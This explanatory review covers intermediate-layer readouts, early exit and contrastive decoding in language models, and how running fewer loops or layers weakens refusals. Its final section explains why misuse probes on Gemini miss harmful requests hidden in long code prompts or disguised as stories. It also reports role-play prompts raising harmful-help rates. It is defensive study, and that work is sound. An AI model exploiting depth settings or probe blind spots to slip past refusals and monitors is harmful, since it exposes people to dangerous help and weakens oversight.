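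Even these gains may not come from better answers inside the model. When Huang and colleagues applied RAEE to Google's Gemma 7B, accuracy on SUBJ rose from 48 to 90 percent, yet the average exit was at layer 0.51 of 28, when the model had barely begun to process the sentence. A likely explanation is that the choice of layer reveals the label. Suppose one early layer answers "subjective" to every sentence and the next answers "objective" to every sentence. The database then lists the first layer for every subjective example and the second for every objective one. Choosing a layer from similar examples therefore amounts to copying their labels, and the model contributes almost nothing.

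A baseline that takes the most common label among the same 12 examples would test this explanation, but the paper's main comparison does not include one. An operator with enough labelled examples to run RAEE could also train an ordinary classifier on them or put a few in the prompt.

### Falling back to an answer without the context

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Wynn and colleagues studied a narrower problem and tested their system more carefully. A user may supply context, such as solved examples or a document, and the operator doesn't know whether it is reliable. The researchers wanted a system that benefits from good context but does not do much worse than a model given no context.

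The system runs the model with the context and uses the usual early-exit rule, answering from the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches λ, the system discards the context and has the full model answer the question without it. A low λ therefore produces many early answers, while a very high λ makes the system ignore most of the context users supply.

To choose λ, Wynn and colleagues compare the system's errors with those of the context-free model:

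loss = error of the system − error without context

For a classification question, each error is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The loss is therefore 1 when the system wrongly answers a question that the model would have got right without the context, −1 when it correctly answers one that the model would have got wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average loss, called the risk, is the net gain with its sign reversed, divided by the number of questions, except that the baseline is the model's context-free answer instead of its usual final output.

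The operator then sets a limit ε on the risk, such as 0.05, and collects a calibration set of questions with their contexts and correct answers. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test checks candidate thresholds on this set and keeps those for which it can guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the average loss on new cases is at most ε.

Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1, so earlier work on early exit set all negative losses to zero, which ignores repairs. If a system breaks 80 answers in 1,000 and repairs 60, the clipped risk is 0.08, which exceeds a limit of 0.05, although the true risk is 0.02. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to both the loss and the limit, then divide each by 2. A limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525, and repairs still offset breakages.

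The researchers tested the method on nine tasks with five models, including Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each that Elhoushi and colleagues had trained for early exit. Eight were classification tasks with solved examples in the prompt, covering sentiment, hate speech and the topic or type of a text. In the main experiments, half the prompts had correct labels and half had wrong ones. Because the models seemed to have memorised the datasets, the researchers replaced the real labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone", and explained in the prompt what each word stood for.

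The average loss stayed within the limit for every model, dataset and limit tested, and also when the share of prompts with wrong labels varied from 5 to 90 percent. At a limit of 0.05, the system ran 53 percent fewer layers on average than the same system calibrated with the older method, which clips losses.

On most of the datasets, early exit was also more accurate than the full model when the examples were wrong, over a broad range of thresholds. At some of those thresholds, it lost no more than 5 percent of the accuracy that correct examples had added. So for these classification tasks, the gain from early answers can outweigh the loss, at least when bad context is common enough.

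In the ninth task, Google's older T5-Large model answered questions about a passage. Some passages contained the answer, and others contained only a plausible wrong one. The dataset has no answer key for the misleading passages, so the researchers used up to five answers from GPT-5 for each question instead. The system fell back to the context-free answer on 3.0 percent of questions with misleading passages and 0.9 percent with helpful ones. When it did so on a misleading passage, the context-free answer was better 71 percent of the time.

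The system was therefore usually right when it fell back on the context-free answer, but it rarely did so. In a separate analysis at a threshold of 0.5, the context-free answer beat the early-exit answer on about 20 percent of the questions with misleading passages, so falling back on only 3 percent of them misses most of the cases in which it would have helped. Requiring a confident layer for every token did not solve this, because the system then discarded the context on every question.

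### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An operator who calibrates on film reviews cannot rely on it for medical notes, or after users change the kind of documents they upload. An attacker who designs context to make the model confidently wrong also breaks this condition. The researchers varied the share of bad examples but recalibrated for each mixture, so they did not test whether the guarantee holds when the distribution changes.

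The limit also applies only to the average across all users. Repairs for users with good context offset breakages for users with bad context, so the second group can do worse than the limit suggests. Wynn and colleagues observed this, and found that for some datasets no threshold worked well for both groups. Clipping the losses is more cautious, but the loss for users with bad context can still exceed the limit. Each group would need separate calibration, but the system can't identify a prompt's group in advance.

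"Safe" here means not much worse than the answer the model would give without the context, so repeating a wrong answer counts as no loss. This baseline is reasonable for film reviews, which these models can often classify without examples. It is of little use when a user asks what notice period a contract requires, because a model that has not seen the contract can only guess.

The researchers allowed exits only in the last half of the network, starting at layer 16 in a 32-layer model. Earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and no confidence threshold could separate the good early answers from the bad ones. They chose the halfway point because it worked on their tasks, and expect other applications may need a different one. They also had to correct the label probabilities for bias towards particular answers before accuracy and confidence were stable across layers.

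Their results for written answers cover only short ones. In a long reply, a model might be confident about only one or two tokens, and the fallback rule would then keep the whole reply. Ordinary models also tend to produce broken text when stopped at an earlier layer, a problem that doesn't show up when they only choose among a few labels.

### Contrasting layers instead of choosing one

A milder approach runs all the layers and uses an earlier one to adjust the final probabilities. The best-known method is Decoding by Contrasting Layers, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed as a way to make models more factual. It scores each candidate token by how much its probability has grown:

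score = log(probability at the last layer / probability at an earlier layer)

At every step, the method compares a range of earlier layers, which the researchers chose using separate questions, and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's, so that it doesn't promote an absurd word whose probability rose from almost nothing.

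The DoLa paper's example is the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is plausible at every depth, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later layers. Suppose the early layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.50 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding picks Seattle. DoLa scores Seattle log(1) = 0 and Olympia log(6) = 1.8, so it picks Olympia.

DoLa is based on the opposite assumption from early exit, that the late layers add knowledge, so it favours answers whose probability grows there. If false examples in the prompt raise a wrong label's probability from 0.05 to 0.30 in those layers, the formula promotes that label just as it would a correct one. Huang (2026) warns in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that disagreement between layers does not indicate which answer is factual.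 An answer's probability may grow in later layers because of a fact, an instruction or a mistake in which the model is becoming more confident.

DoLa's headline result was a gain of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA in Meta's first LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. The gain depends heavily on the measure. On multiple-choice questions, scores that weigh all the true and false options together rose by 13 to 23 points. But the share of questions on which the model's top choice was true rose clearly only in the smallest model, from 25.6 to 32.2 percent, and changed by −1.2 to +0.6 points in the other three.

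On written answers to TruthfulQA questions, DoLa raised the 33-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7 to 49.1 percent, but lowered the share that were true from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. TruthfulQA counts declining to answer as truthful but uninformative, and the model declined 8.2 percent of the time with DoLa, compared with 38.1 percent without it. Much of the improvement therefore came from attempting more answers. An operator who wants fewer false statements would not call that a gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the four models' accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.8 points.

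DoLa gets less useful information from early layers in newer models. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the early layers that DoLa selects in Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 trivia prompts, those layers spread their probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. On average, 0.43 of the early layer's 25 most probable tokens were also in the final layer's top 25. DoLa divides the final probabilities by these nearly equal early ones, which barely changes their order, so it usually picks the token that the model would have picked anyway.

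Yu and colleagues replaced the early layer with a copy of the model that skips a few middle layers but still runs to the end. They chose the layers whose removal most reduced accuracy on a set of TruthfulQA questions. This copy kept an average of 15.5 of the final 25 tokens, so there were shared tokens to contrast. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
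|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.00 | 67.29 | 67.49 |
| NaturalQuestions | 36.98 | 37.34 | 37.62 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 75.41 | 73.41 | 76.55 |
| GSM8K | 77.18 | 78.17 | 81.43 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 88.86 | 79.11 | 92.78 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.03 | 66.46 | 85.19 |

Neither method improves factual recall much, and even PruneCD gains only about half a point. PruneCD does better on arithmetic and TruthfulQA, though the TruthfulQA result is partly due to its designers selecting for it. PruneCD uses a model with layers removed to show which tokens depend on those layers, rather than reading an answer from an intermediate layer.

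Other successors keep DoLa's formula and change how they choose the layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) uses attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens each layer draws on. In LLaMA 7B, one version raised the score over all true and false options from 56.5 to 62.8, but lowered the accuracy of the top choice from 34.6 to 33.4 percent. In Mistral 7B, every version was within 0.2 points of DoLa on all three measures. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes another approach that extends DoLa's reliance on late layers by extrapolating the probabilities past the last layer, as if the network went on.

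### Choosing among answers in a chain of reasoning

Models that reason at length also produce early answers, but these come earlier in the text, and the model has run all its layers to write them. These models often reach an answer, write "wait", try another approach and reach an answer again. Researchers also call it overthinking when a model keeps working after it has found the right answer.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these answers were right. They split each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. Each probe's input was the last layer's state at the end of a part. On MATH's competition problems, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's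 output reached an AUC of 0.84.

The system accepts the first answer whose probe score passes a threshold and stops the model there.

| Rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The probe saved a good deal of computation, but at best it matched the accuracy the model reached by continuing to reason. For the same number of tokens, it was up to 5 points more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers. A harder comparison would be a rule that doesn't need access to the model's internals, such as stopping when the model has reached the same answer twice.

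The threshold also doesn't carry over to other problems. On MATH, the probe's scores closely matched how often the answers were correct, with an average error of 0.03. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same probe to AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the error was 0.28, so a score of 0.85 no longer meant that about 85 percent of such answers were right. On logic puzzles, the probe's AUC was 0.63. A probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67, so the task itself is part of the difficulty.

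### Remedies that need no internal access

Many wrong answers occur because the model lacks a fact, which retrieval can supply but a different choice of layer cannot. In one experiment that Huang reviews, adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy on questions about changing facts and false premises by 47 percentage points under strict marking. That gain is far larger than any that layer contrast achieved on trivia in Llama 3.1. The test questions favoured retrieval, since many were about events too recent for GPT-4 to have learned, but users often ask such questions.

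Retrieval can also supply bad context, because the retrieved text may be wrong or out of date. An operator can test whether the context changes the answer by asking the model twice, once with the context and once without. If the answers differ, the system can search again or show the user both. Wynn and colleagues' fallback already requires the second run on some questions. A simple alternative to their system would fall back whenever the final layer's confidence is below a calibrated threshold, which requires the output probabilities but no internal states. Comparing the two systems would show how much the intermediate layers contribute.

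Revising a finished draft can also improve it in one way while damaging it in another. Huang compares two editors, EFEC and RARR, that revised the same draft answers using the same retrieved evidence. With EFEC, the share of the text that the evidence supported rose 12.9 points, but the draft's original intent was fully preserved in only 16 percent of cases. RARR gained 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 percent. Asking a model to correct itself without new evidence is riskier, since it can introduce errors as well as remove them. Huang therefore recommends counting corrections and regressions separately, which would also make claims about intermediate layers much easier to judge.

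A system can sample several answers and keep the most common one. This requires only the output text, but it can't correct an error that the model usually repeats. When the model's answers or scores suggest that an answer may be unreliable, the system can decline to answer or leave out the doubtful part. For example, if a document gives the place of an event but not the date, the system can usefully give the place and say that the date is missing, which a rule that replaces one complete answer with another can't do.

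Sampling multiplies the text the model has to write, and searches add delay, while reading an intermediate state adds almost no compute or delay once the probe exists. A probe may therefore be worth using where labelled examples are plentiful and the questions stay the same, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic test. Before using a probe to replace answers, an operator should compare it with other methods that use the same amount of compute. These include letting the model reason for longer, which worked about as well as the probe for the smallest model in that test.

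## What happens to refusals when answers are taken early?

Developers intend some of the changes that late layers make to an answer, such as refusals. A model's middle layers may contain the beginnings of a helpful reply to a dangerous request before the model settles on refusing, so a rule that takes answers from those layers to correct distortion could also undo refusals.

The same problem affects other intended changes. A user may ask for a private person's home address, which the model learned in training but withholds. If a user asks who won an obscure match, the intermediate layers may favour one team even though the final output is "I don't know". An employee may ask how long customers have to return goods and attach a new policy that gives them 14 days, while the model learned 30 in training. Using early exit to defend against bad context would do harm here, because the context is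 right. Knowledge that developers have supposedly removed can also remain readable inside a model.

An early answer can be true and still be the wrong one to give. If a user asks for someone's home address, a probe trained to detect correct answers would give the real address a high score, even if the developer wants the model to refuse. Whether a late change is a distortion depends on what the developer wants, and confidence, correctness and disagreement between layers don't measure that. A readout can tell distortions from intended changes, such as refusals, only if someone builds it to do so using labelled examples of both.

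### Running a model with fewer loops

The most detailed measurements of lost refusals come from looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models. These pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here x is the input, h(k) is the state after k loops, and f is the shared block. The operator chooses the number of loops when running the model, and fewer loops take less compute. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models with four loops to predict text after each one. Ouro's early loops are therefore intermediate layers that can often produce fluent text, which is rare in ordinary models.

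Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, gave these models 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests at different numbers of loops. They measured how well the models told the two kinds apart with the refusal gap:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. The researchers also counted how often a harmful request got real, on-topic help. The maths column gives accuracy on 120 GSM8K word problems.

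| Model | Loops | Maths | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | Harmful helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 43.3% | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 27.0% |
| | 2 | 70.0% | 71.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 | 23.6% |
| | 4 | 78.3% | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.737 | 7.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 62.2% |
| | 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 20.5% |
| | 4 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 3.8% |
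| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 0.463 | 34.4% |
| | 2 | 78.3% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 0.801 | 5.4% |
| | 4 | 80.0% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 0.834 | 3.5% |

At half depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89 percent of its maths accuracy, but it helped with about 53 harmful requests instead of 10. A deployer who tested only maths would see a drop of 8 points and might accept it to save compute. The larger Thinking model lost very little at two loops and became much less safe only at one loop, so a depth that is safe for one model may not be safe for another from the same family.

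The smaller Thinking model retained the information that a request was harmful. After a single loop, a probe on its internal state separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 at full depth. The step from recognising harm to refusing seems to have been missing.

Azizi and colleagues identified a direction in the internal state associated with refusal and compared it across loops. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of 0.486 with the one at full depth, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusals, the similarity was 0.842. Strengthening the full-depth direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised refusals of harmful requests from 32 to 91 percent and of harmless ones from 49 to 69 percent. In the other two models, it raised both about equally, so the experiment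 offers evidence about the cause, but strengthening the direction is not a general fix.

Adding loops does not always make a model safer. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro gave fewer harmful replies to plain requests as they added loops, even beyond the four used in training. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that a model given adversarial prompts can be most vulnerable at a middle or later loop. A good safety result at one loop therefore doesn't show that the model is safe at the others.

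### Could the measurement be wrong?

With fewer loops, a model also writes less fluent text, and an automatic judge may count rambling on a harmful topic as help. Azizi and colleagues therefore scored only replies in which at most 25 percent of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones and at most 2 percent of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. This text-quality filter kept 99 percent of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's replies to harmful requests at two loops but only 38 percent at one. The result at two loops, which is half depth, is therefore much more reliable than the larger effect at one loop.

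The researchers measured the effect in four ways:

- They let the model write freely up to a fixed length.
- They limited how long it could reason, then made it give an answer.
- They cut all replies to the same request to the length of the shortest one.
- They had the model write nothing, and compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed sentence that complied and one that refused.

At two or more loops, the first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other. In the fourth method, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ranked the complying sentence higher for 40.5 percent of harmful requests at full depth, 70.0 percent at two loops and 77.0 percent at one. For harmless requests, the figure stayed between 75 and 78 percent. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for that model comes only from its written replies.

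The relative increase depends on how the model picks tokens. In the main tests, it always picked the most probable one. When it sampled tokens at random instead, harmful help from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking rose from 6.8 percent at four loops to 21.0 percent at two. That is about a threefold increase, compared with fivefold in the main tests, though the rise in percentage points is similar.

The claim that refusal disappears faster than maths ability is less certain. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had lost a clearly larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy. The other two models in the table showed the same pattern, but their differences could be due to chance.

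### Ordinary models with missing layers

To check whether any loss of computation has this effect, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model. It solved 73 percent of the 120 maths problems at full depth, but only one problem at three quarters of its depth. The rate at which it gave harmful help also fell, from 8.9 percent to 1.8 percent, but a model this badly damaged can hardly help with anything.

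In a fairer comparison, the researchers removed only two of the 28 layers. The model then kept 62.5 percent of its maths accuracy and 89.4 percent of its refusal gap, although only about a third of its replies to harmful requests passed the filter. The researchers conclude that an ordinary model loses its ability to refuse after its other abilities, whereas a looped model loses it first.

That conclusion holds for models whose layers were simply removed. Ordinary models trained to work with fewer layers can behave much more like the looped ones. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two such systems built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. FlexiDepth can skip any of the last 16 layers, chosen separately for each token, while DiffSkip skips only feed-forward blocks. The table compares them with the full model and with SafeDepth, their own system. Compute is the average work per reply, in trillions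 of operations.

| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Maths accuracy, GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
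| Exam accuracy, MMLU | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Compute, GSM8K | 3.70 | 3.19 | 6.78 | 2.60 |
| Compute, WildJailbreak | 3.97 | 7.07 | 14.05 | 5.34 |

FlexiDepth kept 93 percent of the full model's maths accuracy but gave five times as many harmful replies on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised requests. It also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, so it had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to help.

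Skipping layers did not save computation on the WildJailbreak requests either. The full model's replies were short, often because it refused, while FlexiDepth generated almost three times as much text. DiffSkip got stuck repeating itself in 92 percent of its replies. A deployer who counts only the layers skipped per token would overlook the computation used by these longer and repetitive replies.

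### Which layers matter for refusal?

Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers to see which ones mattered. Running all of them only while the model read the prompt lowered harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 41.67 to 9.6 percent, but raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 12.0 to 27.6 percent. Running them only while it wrote the answer left harmful replies at 36.4 percent. Running them in both phases lowered harmful replies to 7.6 percent and refusals of harmless requests to 7.2 percent.

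In a smaller test where half the replies were initially harmful, they then restored one layer at a time during prompt reading. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced the share of harmful replies to 21.9 percent, while layer 23 made little difference and layer 32 made none. Because the effect depended on which layer was restored, the number of layers a system runs is a poor guide to its safety.

As in the looped models, detecting harm did not guarantee a refusal. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, probe scores at layer 20 marked the prompt as harmful, yet the model still gave a harmful answer. Running or skipping a single later layer determined whether the model refused in a few cases, but in most it had no effect.

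SafeDepth uses this kind of test to train a router, a small network that decides which layers each token should use. When a reply is harmful, the training procedure changes some of the router's choices and generates the reply again. It then trains the router to prefer changes that made the reply safe and useful. This second training stage lowered the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 46.8 to 30.2 percent and reduced maths accuracy by about one point. The final rate is still more than three times the full model's, and MMLU accuracy is 8 points lower. SafeDepth did better on the other collections of harmful prompts, but it is not a substitute for the full model where refusals matter.

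*SafeDepth* is about what the layers do when the model runs. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for where safety training stores refusal. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how often the second model then refused. In their largest test, copying the feed-forward weights made it refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 for the attention weights. Copying the feed-forward weights also made it refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

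When the researchers copied the feed-forward weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the best place to start in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But copying those layers alone produced only 13 refusals in the test of 100 prompts. Adding more layers didn't always increase refusals of harmful prompts. In the same test, the best six of the seven groups produced 64, while all seven produced 61. The test used only prompts on which the two original models had behaved differently, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

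A system that stops after layer 11 may still lose refusals. FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers and lost many refusals anyway, which suggests that later layers have to use what the middle ones provide. Zong and colleagues' result differs from what Halawi and colleagues found for false labels, where late attention heads caused much of the damage. An engineer might be able to weaken those heads without affecting refusals, but neither study tested both effects in the same model.

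Refusal can also depend on the first few tokens of a reply. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed these tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If a reply already began with 40 tokens of harmful text, the model continued harmfully 57.0 percent of the time. Further training that included 256 examples of harmful openings followed by a refusal lowered this to 4.5 percent.

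Using fewer layers for the first tokens of a reply is therefore risky, because a reply that starts by complying may continue that way even if the later tokens use every layer. This may partly explain why restoring layers during prompt reading helped FlexiDepth so much. A model chooses the first token of its reply at the end of its pass over the prompt, so restoring those layers also gives that token full depth.

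### Repairs while the model is running

Azizi and colleagues tested two ways to protect refusals in Ouro without more training. The first was the model's exit gate, which estimates when further loops will no longer help. The number of loops it used for harmful and harmless requests differed by at most 0.058, so the researchers judged that the gate does not solve the problem.

That judgement is a little harsh for one model, Ouro-1.4B. At the setting where it exits earliest, the gate used 46 percent of the full computation and had a refusal gap of 0.70, compared with about 0.47 for a fixed depth using the same amount of computation and 0.71 for the full model. On the other two models, the gate did not do meaningfully better than a fixed depth, so a deployer can't count on this benefit.

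The second repair was to choose a depth for each request. Choosing with hindsight gave Ouro-1.4B a refusal gap of 0.896 at an average of 1.52 loops, better than the full model. But this requires knowing the outcome in advance, as does picking the layer that has the right answer. The researchers then simulated a more realistic rule that used one depth for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. It did about as well as using the same depth for every request.

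However, 57 percent of the test requests were harmful, so giving them all four loops used up most of the allowed computation. Harmful requests would usually be much rarer in real traffic. Based on the figures in the first table, running harmful requests at four loops and harmless ones at two would give Ouro-1.4B a refusal gap of 0.736, compared with 0.737 for the full model. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, the model would average 2.02 loops per request. These figures assume a perfect classifier. A real one would send some harmful requests to the less safe two-loop setting, especially if users disguised them. The approach is still worth testing on realistic traffic.

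### Safety training at every depth

Changing the training worked better. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B further safety training, applied either to the last loop only, as is usual, or to a loop chosen at random for each example.

| Training | Loops | Harmful helped | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 31.7% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 0.539 | 61.7% |
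| | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 0.741 | 80.0% |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 30.0% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.701 | 66.7% |
| | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 0.797 | 78.3% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated help with harmful requests at every depth. But at shallow depths, the usual training did so largely by making the model refuse harmless requests too, while a model trained on random loops distinguished the two kinds of request much better. This advantage at one loop held in three separate training runs. Even so, the model trained on random loops still refused more than half of harmless requests at one loop, which makes it of little use there, so two loops is a more realistic minimum.

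At full depth, maths accuracy was 78.3 percent, the same as before training. Across the three runs it averaged 75.0 percent, or four fewer correct answers out of 120, so any loss of accuracy is small but may not be zero.

The method also worked on Huginn-0125, a model with a different design that normally runs about 32 loops. After ordinary safety training, the model helped with 3.1 percent of harmful requests at full depth and 19.4 percent at four loops. After random-depth training, it helped with 4.0 percent or less at every depth tested. At one loop, though, the refusal gap after random-depth training was 0.003, so the model treated harmful and harmless requests almost alike.

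Training on several depths may do less against deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues found that applying a standard preference-training method to all four Ouro depths at once worked no better than applying it in the usual way. They got better results by giving each later loop its own small set of trainable weights and penalising any loss of safety from one loop to the next. In Azizi and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts, random-depth and last-loop training both reduced harmful help considerably, but last-loop training reduced it slightly more. Random-depth training therefore mainly helps the model refuse fewer harmless requests when it runs at a shallow depth.

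### Early text or a check on the finished answer

For a deployer, the most important question is which part of the system decides what the user sees.

| Design | Source of the reply | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit, fewer loops or skipped layers | The shortened model | Can lose them |
| Early draft with strict checking | The full model, in effect | Keeps the full model's refusals |
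| Probe scores the finished answer | The full model | Leaves them in place |
| Probe chooses among several finished answers | The full model | Can lose them if the probe prefers answers to refusals |

The safer way to save time is to draft tokens with an early loop and check them with the last loop, as Zhu and colleagues propose for Ouro. Strict checking prevents a draft from complying any further than the full model would have. A looser check, which accepts tokens that are merely plausible, does not guarantee this.

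A probe that only scores finished answers cannot remove a refusal itself, but its score can lead the system to replace one. A probe trained on correctness may give a refusal a low score because it contains no factual answer, and a system that retries low-scoring replies would then keep retrying until the model complied. The deployer can prevent this by first identifying refusals, replies that withhold private data, and replies that admit uncertainty, and exempting them from retries.

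A probe for harm can also add protection by flagging requests that the model represents internally as harmful but answers anyway. Some companies already run misuse probes in production for this purpose.

### What to test again when the depth changes

Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro's exit threshold as a single setting that adjusts computation, consistency and "safety strictness" together. Changing it is therefore a safety decision, even if the aim is only to reduce computation. Azizi and colleagues recommend reporting safety as a curve over depth instead of a single score at full depth. If a gate or router chooses the depth, the deployer also needs to test the system with it running, because the system may behave differently than it does at any fixed depth.

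Each test should include harmful and harmless requests, since a low rate of harmful help may only mean that the model refuses everything or can no longer write properly. It should also include adversarial prompts. In one test of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the rate of harmful help for plain requests was 8.0 percent at full depth and 44.7 percent at one loop. A common role-play prompt raised those rates to 71.7 percent and 83.0 percent.

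The studies of shallow models tested refusal but not the other late changes that a developer may want, so a deployer would have to check separately whether the model still withholds private data, admits uncertainty and follows a supplied document. Ordinary judgements can also change. When Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, its answers after two loops matched those after four in only 361 of 1,000 cases.

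Probes also need retesting when the depth changes. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the refusal direction from full depth separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.887 when applied after one loop, while a probe fitted at that loop reached 0.967. A deployer who changes the depth but keeps the old probe and cut-off could weaken both the model's refusals and the monitor meant to catch failures to refuse.

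A test with few requests can miss a low rate of harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful help on 260 independent requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that receives many harmful requests could give many harmful replies. A deployer who needs to rule out lower rates would have to test more requests at every depth the service will use.

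## How are internal readouts used to check deployed models, and how reliable are they?

Google and Anthropic both use probes to detect misuse of their publicly deployed models. Running a probe adds almost no computation, and a high score leads to a closer check or a refusal. Developers can also use probes to look for false or deceptive answers. This use is more relevant to distorted outputs, but most of the evidence on it comes from experiments and is much less encouraging.

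### One harmful request in a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The simplest one scores each token's internal state h at a middle layer, using learned weights w, and averages the scores:

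score = average of (w · h) over all tokens in the prompt

The researchers trained this probe on short prompts. It missed 13.7 percent of short attacks and 99.1 percent of long ones, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between large collections of computer code.

The probe failed on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long and each token scores 10, while the other tokens in a million-token prompt score −1. The average is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.9 percent of long attacks. Its weights have to add up to one, so in a long prompt the harmful tokens get only a small share.

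The redesigned probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. In the example, a window inside the request scores 10 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt contains more windows in which harmless text might score highly. A version that kept the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts.

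The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks disguised in a story missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
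| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The window probe's error rate was close to that of a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had a similar error rate (2.4 percent), but its training cost 22 times as much. The window probe was much weaker against disguise and missed twice as many of the story attacks as Gemini did. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

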